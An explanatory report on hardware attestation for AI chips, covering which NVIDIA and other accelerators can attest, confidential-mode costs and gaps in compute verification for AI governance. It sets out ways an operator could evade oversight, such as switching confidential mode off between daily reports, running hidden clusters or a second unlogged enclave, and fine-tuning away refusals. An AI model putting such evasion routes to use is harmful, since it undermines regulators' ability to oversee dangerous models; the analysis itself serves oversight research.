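# AI chips that hardware attestation does not cover: older, consumer, Chinese and switched-off accelerators

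## What does attestation prove, and what does it leave unseen?

In hardware attestation, a computer chip produces a signed report of its identity and of the firmware and settings it started with. Someone at a distance can then check the machine without taking its owner's word. Cloud customers already do this before they send secret data to a rented computer. AI governance researchers have proposed that a regulator or a rival state could also use such reports to learn which AI models run on which machines. This would cover only chips that can attest, have the feature switched on and send their reports to somebody. Older chips, consumer graphics cards, Chinese designs and chips with the feature switched off may not be covered. These chips matter most where someone who already controls a powerful model wants a copy that no longer refuses dangerous requests.

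An accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for the arithmetic of AI, such as an NVIDIA GPU, a Google TPU or a Huawei Ascend. Governance proposals so often start from these chips because the most advanced models need them in large numbers and very few companies make them (Petrie and Aarne, 2025, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*). A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and the total number of FLOP measures how much computing a job takes. Because chips differ in speed, analysts count them in H100-equivalents, the number of NVIDIA H100 GPUs with the same computing power. One H100 performs roughly 10^15 FLOP per second in the number formats common in AI training.

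Training a model produces a very large set of numbers, called its weights. Anyone who has the weights can run the model, alter it, or copy the weights like any other file.

Safeguards here are the refusals that developers train into their models, such as refusing to help build a weapon. Filters that screen a model's inputs and outputs are separate software, and a person who runs the model on their own machines can leave them out. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model, usually with a small fraction of the original computing. Developers use it to add safeguards, but further training can also remove them because they are part of the model's weights.

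### From factory key to verdict

NVIDIA publishes only part of how its chips perform attestation. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs the H100's procedure from patents, talks, source code and the researchers' own experiments.

Attestation begins in the factory, where the manufacturer burns a private key into each chip. NVIDIA states that software, firmware and the host computer never have access to this key. A certificate ties the key to the chip, another certificate vouches for the first, and so on through a chain of five to a root certificate that NVIDIA signs itself. The key and the circuitry around it are the chip's root of trust, so the credibility of every later step depends on how carefully the vendor makes and guards these keys.

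When the chip powers on, it runs a small program from read-only memory, which checks NVIDIA's signature on the next piece of firmware before starting it. This is called secure boot. A valid signature shows only that the firmware came from NVIDIA, and an old version with a known security hole has one too. Measured boot therefore also records a hash of what the chip loads, a short number that changes if the input changes. During start-up the chip also derives a second key pair for signing reports, and the factory key certifies that pair.

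A verifier, the party that checks the operator's claims, sends the chip a random number and requests a report. The chip returns a signed report containing 64 records, which are roughly fingerprints of firmware components and settings, and data identifying the driver and firmware versions. One check listed in NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* is that the random number in the report matches the one the verifier sent, which stops an operator from passing off an old report as new.

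The verifier checks the certificates up to the root. Gu and colleagues explain that it uses its own copy of the root certificate because a compromised driver could supply a false one. It also queries an NVIDIA service for revoked certificates. Then it compares the chip's measurements with a file of reference values, which NVIDIA generates with each build of its driver and its firmware. The chip fails if any measurement doesn't match. According to NVIDIA's *Architecture Overview*, either the company's remote service or a program on the customer's own machine can do this comparison.

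Intel's attestation service passes GPU evidence on to NVIDIA, and Intel (2026) includes a sample of the response. For each GPU, the sample lists the model, a unique identifying number, and the driver and firmware versions. It also records that debugging is off, secure boot is on and the measurements match. A single true-or-false value summarizes the results for up to eight GPUs.

### What a passing report covers

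Passing attestation shows that a genuine chip of a particular model, with a particular identity, started with approved firmware and settings. It does not show which weights the chip later loaded or which job it ran.

The GPU's report does not even cover the driver, the program on the host computer that passes work to the GPU. In a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a user reported that the check still passed after they loaded a modified driver. The reply was that the "driver" measurements cover firmware that the driver loads onto the GPU, and that NVIDIA's attestation does not check the driver directly. Assurance about the driver has to come from the host's main processor, through a separate attestation procedure.

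Proposals for verifying AI models build on this. They use confidential computing, in which work runs in a hardware-protected area that the machine's owner cannot read, with attestation to prove it. The main processor measures the software that starts in this area. If that software hashes the weights it loads and logs each job, an attestation report on the software is also indirect evidence about the weights and the jobs. Petrie and Aarne name Mithril Security and EQTY Lab as companies working on such records to show how a developer trained a model.

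*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper led from the research organisation RAND, describes a more ambitious version. The operator would declare whether each job is training or ordinary use, and where in memory the weights and data are stored. Measured software would check the declaration against the code and the movement of data, then sign a certificate. Baker and colleagues consider this check an open research problem, because an operator could disguise weights or data as something else. They also expect the security features of current chips to have exploitable flaws.

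Attestation also covers only the protected area, or trusted execution environment (TEE), that produces it. In *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, a fellowship project at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Gloria Z (2026) points out that the same machine could host a second TEE with a different model and no logging, without changing the first one's reports. Even a small share of unaccounted computing can matter. In Gloria Z's rough calculation, a data centre has 10,000 GPUs that each perform 10^15 FLOP per second, and one per cent of this capacity is unaccounted for. That one per cent would reach 10^24 FLOP, the strict threshold in MIRI's proposed treaty, in about 100 days.

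### Declared and undeclared computing

In the cases so far, the verifier at least knows that the chips exist. A report is evidence about the chip that sends it. If a listed chip stops reporting, the verifier can ask its operator why. If a chip was never listed, the verifier can't learn anything from the lack of a report, because it would receive the same reports whether a warehouse held ten thousand unlisted GPUs or none.

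This hardly matters in the commercial setting for which companies developed attestation. Gu and colleagues explain that NVIDIA's design is meant to protect against a cloud provider's administrator, or an intruder with the same powers, who tries to read or tamper with a customer's data. It is not meant to stop a provider from denying service. A customer who receives no valid report sends no data and loses nothing. The customer has leverage because the machine cannot do the work without that data, but a regulator has no such leverage over an operator that already holds the model's weights. The operator's chips will run the model whether or not they report to anyone.

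Baker and colleagues organise verification around this difference. In their framework, companies and states declare which large clusters of AI chips they own and what they do with them. The verifier then has to check that the declared uses are compliant and, separately, that there are no undeclared ones. Each of these checks splits in two, making four tasks.

| Task | What the verifier must establish | What attestation, with added software, could contribute |
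|---|---|---|
| 1.A | Declared jobs ran as declared | Signed certificates that link a result to its code, data and weights |
| 1.B | Declared models and data meet the rules | Tests inside a protected area, with a signed result |
| 2.A | Known clusters did no other large jobs | A tamper-resistant count of certificates, or a tally of chip-hours |
| 2.B | No large clusters exist outside the declarations | Nothing, unless the hidden chips themselves refuse unapproved work |

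Certificates could in principle deal with the first three, but Baker and colleagues state that they leave 2.B open. The tally of chip-hours also depends on 2.B, because it compares the hours on the certificates with the hours that all the operator's chips could have run, so the verifier has to know how many chips there are.

The exception in the last row is a chip that runs only if its work complies with the rules or if it regularly receives a fresh licence. If every AI chip were like that, a hidden cluster would be useless for forbidden work. But chips must have this lock before anyone hides them. Baker and colleagues note that somebody would first have to find chip factories, and perhaps older clusters, probably with satellite images and other methods that don't involve attestation.

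Strength on three tasks does not make up for weakness on the fourth. Suppose a regime detects 95 per cent of false declarations but only one hidden cluster in ten. An operator who wants to avoid detection will choose the hidden cluster and have a ten per cent chance of being caught. Baker and colleagues make the same argument in general form, but caution that an operator might also spread small violations over several tasks.

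Their framework covers only large-scale computing, which they define as thousands of high-end chips working for several months. They chose that scope partly to keep inspectors away from small clusters and consumer hardware. This limit matters for safeguards because, as they concede, a frontier model may not need to run at scale to be dangerous. Fine-tuning also takes much less computing than the training they had in view. To rule out undeclared fine-tuning, "no undeclared clusters" would have to cover clusters far below their threshold, which are harder to find and far more numerous.

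### Capable, enabled, enrolled

Attestation covers a chip only if the chip can attest (capable), the feature is turned on (enabled), and the chip's reports reach a verifier (enrolled).

The A100, NVIDIA's main data-centre GPU before the H100, is still a useful AI chip, but it cannot perform hardware attestation. NVIDIA's *Attestation* documentation requires an H100 or a later GPU that supports confidential computing, and changing an A100's settings will not make it meet that requirement.

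An H100 supports confidential computing, but only when its confidential mode is on. Intel's C client software, for example, will not collect attestation evidence while the mode is off. Gu and colleagues assume that whoever controls the host machine can change this setting, and a change takes effect when the GPU next resets.

A newer B200 may support attestation and have it enabled but still not be enrolled. NVIDIA supplies a program that owners can use to verify their own GPUs, and they do not have to show anyone the result. The nearest thing to mass enrolment is Fleet Intelligence, a free monitoring service that NVIDIA made generally available in May 2026. A small program on each machine collects signed measurements from the GPU and sends them to NVIDIA's verification service, daily or on demand, and the owner sees a pass or a fail on a dashboard. The service is meant to help owners keep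 their machines healthy, and NVIDIA describes it as opt-in and installed by the customer. A regulator could count as the verifier only if the owner or NVIDIA passed the results on.

The manufacturer determines whether a chip is capable of attestation, but the operator being monitored largely decides whether it is enabled and enrolled. The operator can also reverse that decision later, so a count of capable chips gives only an upper limit on how many are covered.

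### The person to be checked

The party to be checked lawfully controls a model's training and weights. It may be a company's chief executive, a small group around the chief executive, or a government that runs its own AI programme or can give orders to a company that does. This party wants a version of the model that no longer refuses requests. Developers can have a proper reason to make such a version, such as testing what a model could do in the wrong hands. The worry is that the version will be hidden from those who are supposed to oversee its use, which means the board or national regulator for a company, and other states or domestic institutions for a government.

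Most of the protections around a frontier model are designed to stop thieves and outside users, rather than the person who controls the model. A thief has to get the weights out of a guarded network, and attestation helps here because the owner can encrypt the weights and release the key only to machines that pass. An outside user has no access to the weights and can only send requests to a service, subject to trained refusals, filters and the possible loss of their account. The person in control does not need to break in or coax the model into answering, because they can change the encryption keys, filters and access rules, and choose which chips to use.

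Confidential computing assumes that the party running the machine and the party with something to protect are different and do not trust each other. Gloria Z observes that in a treaty they may be the same party, or may collude. Such an operator also has physical possession of the chips and can attempt hardware attacks that a cloud customer would consider far-fetched. A government may also have influence over the chip vendor. Anyone who could get the vendor to certify a key of their choosing could produce valid reports with any contents, without having the chip.

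Whistleblowers and interviews are also weaker against a leader who can pick the staff and the machines. Baker and colleagues put real weight on these methods for large projects, and count 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, not including Microsoft's staff. They doubt that the methods would be robust for small deployments, because so few people need to know. The same doubt applies to a small fine-tuning job.

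## Which accelerators can attest?

A leader who picks the machines can choose from many chips that cannot attest. Chinese designs raise separate questions of trust. Among other chips, the clearest evidence of working attestation comes from NVIDIA, which offers confidential computing with attestation on its Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin data-centre hardware. Its older GPUs and some Blackwell products lack the full set of features.

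The table below shows which accelerators can attest, by vendor and generation. "Unlisted" means a product does not appear on NVIDIA's published lists of supported hardware, which is weaker evidence than a statement that it is unsupported. "Unknown" means evidence is missing, not that the chip cannot attest. "With consent" means an outside verifier can check the chip's reports once the operator has enabled and enrolled the chip.

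| Accelerator | Root of trust | Remote attestation | Confidential computing | Open to an outside verifier? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA Volta (V100) and Turing (T4) | Firmware checks only | No | No | No |
| NVIDIA Ampere (A100) | Yes, for secure boot | Firmware only, on boards with an extra security chip | Private preview on Azure | Not through NVIDIA's current service |
| NVIDIA Hopper (H100, H200) | Yes | Yes | Yes, for one GPU or eight | With consent |
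| NVIDIA Blackwell (B200) | Yes | Yes | Yes, for one GPU or up to eight | With consent |
| NVIDIA Blackwell (B300, GB200) | Yes for B300, unknown for GB200 | Unlisted | Unlisted | Unknown |
| NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 | Yes | Yes | Yes, for a rack of 72 GPUs | With consent |
| RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell, Server Edition | Yes | Yes | Yes, for one GPU | With consent |
| RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell, workstation editions | Unknown | Unlisted | Unlisted | Unknown |
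| GeForce gaming cards | Unknown | Unlisted | Unlisted | Unknown |
| DGX Spark desktop machine | Unknown | Unlisted | No | Unknown |
| Google TPU | Unknown | Unknown | No | Unknown |
| AMD Instinct, Amazon Trainium, Intel Gaudi | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

### Why an update cannot add attestation

NVIDIA says its GPUs have authenticated their firmware since the V100, a data-centre GPU from 2017. The Turing and Ampere generations added encrypted firmware, a way to revoke old versions, and countermeasures against fault injection, in which an attacker physically disturbs a chip to cause an error. Hopper introduced measured boot and the on-chip root of trust behind its signed reports.

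The earlier protections help a chip reject bad firmware, but they produce no evidence that a remote verifier can check. The verifier would have to trust the owner's claim that the machine even contained a V100.

An H100 receives its signing key in the factory, and a later update cannot safely give one to an older chip such as the V100. If NVIDIA sent keys to V100s already in use, each key would pass through a computer that the owner controls, and an owner who copied it could sign reports for any machine. A V100 could perhaps generate its own key, but NVIDIA would have no factory record showing that the key belonged to a real V100 rather than a program imitating one.

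Measured boot has a similar problem, because the chain of measurements has to start with code that nobody can change, like the H100's read-only start-up program. If NVIDIA added a measuring program years later, it would run on top of older code and could not reliably detect tampering with that code.

Confidential computing needs additional circuits. The H100 has hardware firewalls that block outside access to its protected memory, and its data-transfer engines encrypt whatever leaves that memory. NVIDIA's engineers requested these features late in the H100's hardware development, and several teams still managed to fit them in, but nobody can add such circuits to a finished chip.

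Old chips can remain useful without hardware attestation. NVIDIA's *Version 595.71.05(Linux)/596.36(Windows)*, the notes for an April 2026 driver, still lists the A100, the smaller A10 and the Turing-generation T4 as supported. Owners of these GPUs receive new software, but it does not add confidential computing to them.

### What became of the A100

The A100 is more complicated than a flat no, because NVIDIA twice gave it part of what attestation requires.

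NVIDIA (2022) describes two variants of the circuit board for an A100 with 80 gigabytes of memory, only one of which supports firmware attestation. In both, the GPU has its own root of trust, which supports secure boot and prevents a return to older firmware. One variant also has a separate security chip, the CEC1712, which checks the GPU's stored firmware before allowing the GPU to start and adds firmware attestation and key revocation. An owner can tell the variants apart by their part numbers.

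A severe shortage of the extra chip, the CEC1712, then limited the supply of boards that had it, according to NVIDIA's undated customer notice, *Introduction of Alternate Ampere PCIe Products Without CEC*. NVIDIA decided to sell this A100 and five other Ampere cards, the A40, A30, A16, A10 and A2, both with and without the chip. It expected the GPU's built-in protections to be sufficient for most customers, but advised those who were using the missing features and had special regulatory requirements or higher security standards to review the change.

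Lenovo Press' *ThinkSystem NVIDIA A100 PCIe 4.0 GPU* confirms that cards without the extra chip cannot attest their firmware, and adds that customers can mix both kinds when they upgrade machines. A register that recorded only "A100" would therefore not show which cards can do so. Even cards with the chip lack the confidential mode that NVIDIA's current attestation service requires.

The more ambitious attempt was Ampere Protected Memory, which NVIDIA and Microsoft tested on the Azure cloud in 2022. It drew on a feature that stops people from copying protected films. When the GPU plays such a film, it keeps the decoded frames in a region of memory that most of its circuits cannot copy from. NVIDIA's engineers realised that new firmware could use a similar region for confidential work.

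According to Microsoft, the GPU's driver ran in a protected area on the main processor and first requested an attestation report from the GPU. If the report passed, the driver and a small security processor on the GPU set up a shared secret key. The driver encrypted data before sending it, and the security processor decrypted the data and copied it into the protected region. Customers in the private preview could use machines with up to four A100s.

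This kept customers' data confidential but not their code, and it could not guarantee that attackers hadn't altered either. Microsoft's next preview, announced in its *Preview* (2023), used the H100, which had the hardware for both kinds of protection, and let customers request attestation themselves. H100 machines later became generally available on Azure, according to NVIDIA's *Now in General Availability*, which also describes the H100 as the first GPU with confidential computing. NVIDIA's current list for confidential containers includes no Ampere GPUs, so the A100 version seems never to have left preview.

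Microsoft wrote that NVIDIA gave the A100's root of trust a unique identity and a certificate during manufacture, and that the GPU could sign attestation reports, but NVIDIA's product brief from the same year rules out firmware attestation by the GPU chip alone. The most likely explanation is that the preview relied on special firmware to use functions that NVIDIA never offered in the ordinary product. If so, some A100s may already contain a usable key, and NVIDIA could in principle retrofit them with a limited form of attestation. Owners could not do this alone, because secure boot accepts only firmware that NVIDIA has signed.

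### Why a newer chip may still not attest

Buying a Blackwell product does not guarantee attestation either. The datasheet for the 96-gigabyte RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition lists confidential computing and secure boot with a root of trust (NVIDIA, 2025). Software support followed in August 2025, when NVIDIA (2025) added the card to its release notes. In confidential mode, the card encrypts traffic between the GPU and its memory chips outside the GPU package. The H100 does not encrypt its memory because that memory is in the same package as the processor, where NVIDIA considers it safe from everyday physical attack tools.

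The DGX Spark, a small desktop computer, also has a Blackwell GPU, which its GB10 chip combines with an Arm processor. A user on NVIDIA's developer forum asked whether the GB10 had the security features that NVIDIA advertised for Blackwell, and the reply in *Confidential computing support for DGX Spark / GB10* was that the DGX Spark does not support confidential computing. For the Jetson AGX Thor, a Blackwell computer for robots, the reply in *Enabling NVIDIA Confidential Computing (CC) and TDISP on Jetson AGX Thor* was that the feature seemed to be only for discrete GPUs, which are separate from the main processor.

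The same user asked whether the DGX Spark's limitation applied to the GB200, a much larger data-centre product that also combines Blackwell GPUs with an Arm processor. The reply was that the limitation was specific to the GB10. This suggests that the GB200 can support confidential computing, but a short forum answer is weak evidence, and NVIDIA's released list for confidential containers does not include the GB200.

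Cards that share a chip design can differ in their official support for confidential computing. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia RTX Pro 6000 up close*, all three editions of the RTX PRO 6000 use the GB202 chip found in the GeForce RTX 5090 gaming card. NVIDIA lists the Server Edition for confidential computing, but not the two workstation editions or the gaming card.

The other cards may be unable to attest because NVIDIA does not give them signing keys, disables some of their circuits in the factory, or does not supply the necessary firmware. The reason affects whether gaming cards could attest later. Firmware could perhaps activate a key that was already there, but no update could safely add a missing factory key. Until NVIDIA documents a way to enable attestation on GeForce cards, verifiers should not assume these cards can attest.

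A card's age is therefore a poor guide to whether it can attest. The L40 and L4, two data-centre cards from the Ada Lovelace generation, came to market at about the same time as the H100 but are also missing from the list. A verifier would need the exact model and edition of each card, because "Blackwell" or "bought after 2022" is too broad.

### The rest of the server

A capable GPU also needs a host computer whose main processor can isolate a virtual machine (a software-defined computer within the physical one) from the host's administrator. The GPU can then join that protected area. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) specifies an Intel processor with the TDX feature or an AMD processor with the SEV feature, preferably in its stronger version, SEV-SNP.

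NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for its confidential containers, a package for running protected jobs in data centres, list AMD's Milan and Genoa and Intel's Emerald Rapids and Granite Rapids as the only supported processors. An H100 in a server with an older processor still has its factory key, but the machine as a whole cannot provide NVIDIA's standard confidential computing.

The firmware also has to match. NVIDIA's August 2025 release notes give minimum firmware versions for the H100 and H200, and for the H800 and H20, which NVIDIA designed for sale in China under American export controls. NVIDIA's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* lists which combinations of GPU, firmware, driver and confidential mode work together. Customers who use the security features with version 1.8.0 or later of the firmware for eight-GPU Hopper systems cannot go back to version 1.7.1 or earlier.

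NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* gives the example of a Dell server with two AMD processors and eight RTX PRO 6000 Server Edition cards. The installer has to confirm the processors' microcode, the BIOS version and settings, the firmware for AMD's security feature, and the firmware and mode of every GPU. For confidential containers, NVIDIA's *Supported Platforms* also requires the owner to configure every GPU in a machine for confidential computing.

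These conditions make the lack of a valid report hard to interpret. The cause may be an unsuitable processor in the H100's server, old firmware or a mismatched driver, and the owner may not be hiding anything. But an operator who wanted to avoid attestation could point to the same faults and delay repairs. A rule requiring attestation would have to cover the whole server and set a deadline for fixing faults.

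NVIDIA's published list is also an imperfect guide to what its chips can do, because it covers only the confidential-container package. It omits Vera Rubin, although NVIDIA advertises confidential computing for it. An earlier NVIDIA draft listed the B300, a later Blackwell GPU, for both single-GPU and multi-GPU use, but the released version omits it. NVIDIA also names the B300 when describing Blackwell's hardware root of trust, so the chip may well have the necessary circuits.

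### One GPU, eight or seventy-two

Many AI jobs need more than one GPU, so the number that can share a protected area determines which jobs attestation can cover. NVIDIA's documents show that confidential computing on GPUs already supported multi-GPU work by April 2026, when Ansari (2026) wrote in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that it did not. Ansari took this claim from an earlier paper by Petrie and colleagues, who had noted that NVIDIA suggested it would add support in its next generation.

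Hopper already had a multi-GPU mode in 2025, called Protected PCIe. It places eight GPUs and the four switches that connect them in one confidential virtual machine. NVIDIA announced its general availability for the H100 and H200, and said that attestation in this mode measures the switches as well as the GPUs. But data travels unencrypted over the fast links between the GPUs, and NVIDIA supports the mode only in air-cooled systems with exactly eight GPUs and four switches.

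NVIDIA's documents from August 2025 were inconsistent about Blackwell. Nertney and Mandakolathur's white paper described a mode in which up to eight Blackwell GPUs share a virtual machine and encrypt the links between them. The release notes from the same month allowed only one Blackwell GPU per virtual machine, but described this limit as temporary. The later release notes for confidential containers resolve the inconsistency by including the B200 in both single-GPU and multi-GPU form, in a version that NVIDIA describes as generally available. The RTX PRO 6000 Server Edition is still limited to one GPU per virtual machine.

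NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72 extends the protected area to a whole rack. The system has 72 Rubin GPUs and 36 of NVIDIA's own Vera CPUs, and the company describes them and their connections as a single security domain. NVIDIA says the system is in full production.

Ansari's broader concern about scale still applies. A frontier training run can use thousands of GPUs, far more than one such area contains. Each group of eight or 72 could attest separately, but the verifier would also need evidence that the groups worked on the same declared job. In the August 2025 release, confidential computing was also incompatible with GPUDirect RDMA, which speeds up work across several machines by letting network equipment read and write GPU memory directly.

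NVIDIA was still working on these problems in 2026. In the outline of a talk for that June, two of its engineers promised to present a solution for confidential computing across several machines (Nertney and Gilson, 2026). They also listed obstacles to attesting dozens of GPUs, processors and switches as one system. Vendors implement the standards inconsistently, and a verifier has to confirm that the separate components belong to the same system. Otherwise a genuine component elsewhere could answer for one that would fail attestation. These difficulties matter less for a fine-tuning job that fits within one server.

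Confidential bare metal, NVIDIA's newest option for dedicated machines, lets an AI lab run its models on a whole machine while keeping the owner of the infrastructure out. It has a different drawback for regulators, because NVIDIA specifies that the lab's own host software and administrators remain trusted. A regulator who wanted to check the lab's leader would therefore be relying on people who answer to that leader.

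### Chips from other vendors

There is much less evidence about accelerators from other companies. According to elsiejang1, in *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, Google's TPUs do not yet support confidential computing. They may still have a root of trust or be able to sign a simpler report about their firmware. It is unclear whether AMD's Instinct, Amazon's Trainium or Intel's Gaudi has any of these three features. A regulator would need each vendor to document how the chip obtains its key, what it measures at start-up, and how outsiders can check the result.

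The gap matters because leading AI companies also use chips that NVIDIA doesn't make. As elsiejang1 notes, Anthropic trains and runs its models on TPUs, Amazon's chips and NVIDIA GPUs, and OpenAI announced deals with AMD and Broadcom in October 2025 to supplement its NVIDIA hardware. elsiejang1 warns that weights are only as secure as the least secure chip or data centre where they run. Oversight has the same weakness, because enrolling all of a company's B200s would leave its other accelerators uncovered.

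Google and Amazon also design their own accelerators and run large numbers of them in their own data centres. If either company added attestation and controlled the root key, an outside verifier would rely on the company under inspection to vouch for its own chips. An independent body would have to audit how the company made and guarded the keys before a verifier could put much trust in those reports.

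## What is lost when confidential mode is switched off?

An H100 can attest, but it normally runs with confidential mode off, which NVIDIA describes as the GPU's standard operation. Owners who want the extra protection have to turn it on. A third setting is for software developers. A verifier gets different evidence in each setting.

| Setting | What the GPU does | What a verifier can learn |
|---|---|---|
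| Off | Runs normally, with no confidential-computing features active | On Hopper, nothing through the usual tools; on newer chips, probably identity and firmware |
| On | Blocks outside access to protected memory, encrypts traffic with the main processor and disables performance counters | Identity, firmware and security settings, in a signed report |
| Developer tools | Works as in "on", but with security protections disabled and performance counters enabled | The same kind of signed report, which also reveals the developer setting |

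Performance counters record how hard each part of a chip is working. NVIDIA disables them in confidential mode because an attacker could use them to infer secrets. Programmers need them to find out why their code is slow, so the developer setting turns them back on. A verifier can still identify a chip in this setting but should not trust the chip's protected area.

### Who controls the setting

The host computer's administrator can change the mode from the host or through the server's management controller, a small separate computer for remote maintenance. Lenovo tells its customers that the setting persists across reboots.

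Switching a whole cluster takes little more work. NVIDIA's *Managing the Confidential Computing Mode* tells administrators to edit a label on each machine, and NVIDIA's software then changes the GPUs to match. The label can be set to on, off or Protected PCIe, the mode for eight-GPU Hopper systems. A second label records which mode the software last applied. Both labels are kept in the operator's own management system, so an outsider would still need the GPU's signed report as evidence of the mode.

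The person who controls this switch is the one confidential computing is meant to keep out. Gu and colleagues explain that attestation makes up for this, because software in the customer's virtual machine can check the GPU's report before letting the GPU start work.

A regulator who receives one report a day learns only what state the GPU was in at that moment. Confidential mode could be off for the rest of the day. Each change of mode requires a reset, during which firmware wipes the GPU's memory, so the next report could pass without any sign of the work done in between.

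### What confidential mode costs

Operators have several reasons to leave confidential mode off, of which researchers have measured the loss of speed most carefully. The mode slows data and commands travelling between the GPU and the main processor, because both ends have to encrypt and decrypt them. On some systems it also slows traffic between GPUs for the same reason. The GPU still does arithmetic and reads its own memory at full speed.

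Confidential mode slows machines most when they keep loading different models. In *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs*, Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues (2025) ran several language models in turn on one H100. Throughput, the work finished in a given time, was 45 to 70 per cent higher with the mode off, which means that turning it on cut throughput by 31 to 41 per cent. They attribute this mainly to the encryption needed to load each model. In 2023 NVIDIA measured the encrypted link at about 4 gigabytes per second, and at that speed it takes about 20 seconds to fill an H100's 80 gigabytes of memory.

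The loss is smaller when one model stays loaded. In July 2026, Wang, Waqas and Smith sent a steady stream of requests to two fairly small models on a rented H100 (*Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*). Confidential mode reduced the text produced per second by 15.0 per cent for one model and 17.5 per cent for the other. They report 17.7 and 21.1 per cent because they divide the difference by the slower, confidential speed. The first piece of an answer also took 22 to 28 per cent longer to arrive.

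The newer B200 can do much better, but only with suitable software. For *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) ran the same jobs on the same machine in June 2026 with confidential computing on and off. They work at Confidential.ai, which presumably gains if the performance loss looks small, although they also published some very poor results. The table puts their measurements beside the others. Inference means running a finished model.

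| Source and date | Hardware | Model and job | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Martínez Ibarra and colleagues, May 2025 | One H100 | Inference, swapping several models | 31–41% |
| Wang and colleagues, July 2026 | One H100 | Inference, Mistral-7B | 15.0% |
| Wang and colleagues, July 2026 | One H100 | Inference, Qwen3-30B-A3B | 17.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid, June 2026 | One B200 | Inference, Qwen3-8B, software as shipped | 35–39% |
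| Asad and Grunseid, June 2026 | One B200 | Inference, Qwen2.5-72B, patched software | Under 1% |
| Asad and Grunseid, June 2026 | Four B200s | Inference, MiniMax-M2.7 | About 1.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid, June 2026 | Eight B200s | Inference, MiniMax-M2.7 | About 3% |
| Asad and Grunseid, June 2026 | Eight B200s | Training, in-house models of 41 and about 43 billion parameters | 10–13% |

Software matters so much because a language model produces text in many small steps, and the main processor may send the GPU well over a hundred commands for each step. Asad and Grunseid found that sending a command took about 3.5 microseconds with confidential mode off and 15.7 with it on. In an artificial test with 181 commands per step, confidential mode made each step take 2.4 times as long. When they recorded all the commands in advance and sent them as a single command, the step took only about 4 per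 cent longer.

Training is harder to speed up. The GPUs have to exchange results constantly, and Asad and Grunseid attribute the whole 10 to 13 per cent slowdown to encrypting that traffic. NVIDIA avoided this slowdown on eight-GPU Hopper systems by removing encryption from the links between GPUs. Asad and Grunseid tested only one machine, so the slowdown for a frontier training run across thousands of GPUs is unknown. If it stayed at 10 to 13 per cent, a company with 10,000 GPUs would lose the work of 1,000 to 1,300 of them.

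Confidential mode is also inconvenient. According to NVIDIA's November 2025 operations guide, operators cannot use the features that split one GPU into several smaller ones or help several programs share a GPU. The GPU's firewalls block some developer tools, and some timing measurements become inaccurate. A fault in older versions of a common virtualisation program also means that the host needs twice as much memory as its virtual machines can use.

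A cloud company can recover these costs from customers who want to keep their data secret. A lab that runs its own model on its own machines gains less, mainly some protection against a dishonest administrator or an intruder. It would probably leave the mode off unless a regulator or a major customer insisted. By mid-2026, lost speed was a weak objection to requiring the mode for inference on well-configured B200s, but still a reasonable one for training and for inference on H100s.

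### A genuine chip doing unknown work

With confidential mode off, a verifier may still be able to confirm that a chip is genuine and that nobody has altered its firmware. But without a protected area, the verifier has no trustworthy record of what the chip is computing.

NVIDIA's monitoring service, Fleet Intelligence, sends the company signed measurements for daily or on-demand checks, along with data on power use, temperature, memory traffic, errors and how busy each GPU is. The service attests only Blackwell and Vera Rubin GPUs. Hopper GPUs can use only its monitoring, even though the H100, a Hopper GPU, can attest in confidential mode.

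NVIDIA most likely built the service for GPUs running normally, with confidential mode off, though its announcement does not confirm this. Confidential mode disables the performance counters, which would be awkward for a product meant to show how well GPUs are working. Hopper's usual attestation tools need confidential mode, but the newer chips can probably produce a signed report without it.

Suppose a company has two B200s in Fleet Intelligence. It uses one to answer customers' questions and the other to fine-tune a model to stop refusing dangerous requests. Both chips are genuine, run approved firmware and pass the daily check. The dashboard may show that both are busy and drawing a lot of power, but NVIDIA's list of the data it collects does not include the model's name, a hash of its weights or the type of job.

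The health data is also weaker evidence than the signed measurements. The power and activity figures come from a program on a computer that the owner controls, and NVIDIA does not describe the GPU signing them. The figures are good enough for an owner who wants to find a failing chip, but a regulator would have to consider whether the owner had reason to change them.

### Who now has to report

When NVIDIA first described its Fleet Intelligence software in 2025, it called the service optional and stressed that its GPUs had no hardware tracking technology. On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA announced that it would require the software for "non-US Neocloud providers", which are companies outside the US whose main business is renting out GPUs. The aim is to combat smuggling by letting customers verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US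 agency that enforces export controls.

NVIDIA said more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs were already in the service. It did not give a start date for the requirement, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). The article cites an estimate from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, that such location checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best. That would often be enough to show that a chip was in the wrong country, but not to identify the building it was in.

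NVIDIA has some power to enforce the rule because these companies want to buy more chips. *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* (Tom's Hardware) reported that cloud providers in the region would have to join a monitoring programme to qualify as official partners. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reported that a sales executive at a server company with customers in Malaysia said the company would adopt the tool if that helped it get approval for GPUs.

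The requirement does not apply to American cloud companies, or to AI labs anywhere that run their models on their own machines. It also does not apply to governments and universities with their own clusters, unless they rent out GPUs as a business. The service supports only NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs from Hopper onwards, which excludes the A100, gaming cards and every other vendor's chips. Somebody who has smuggled GPUs has no reason to install the service.

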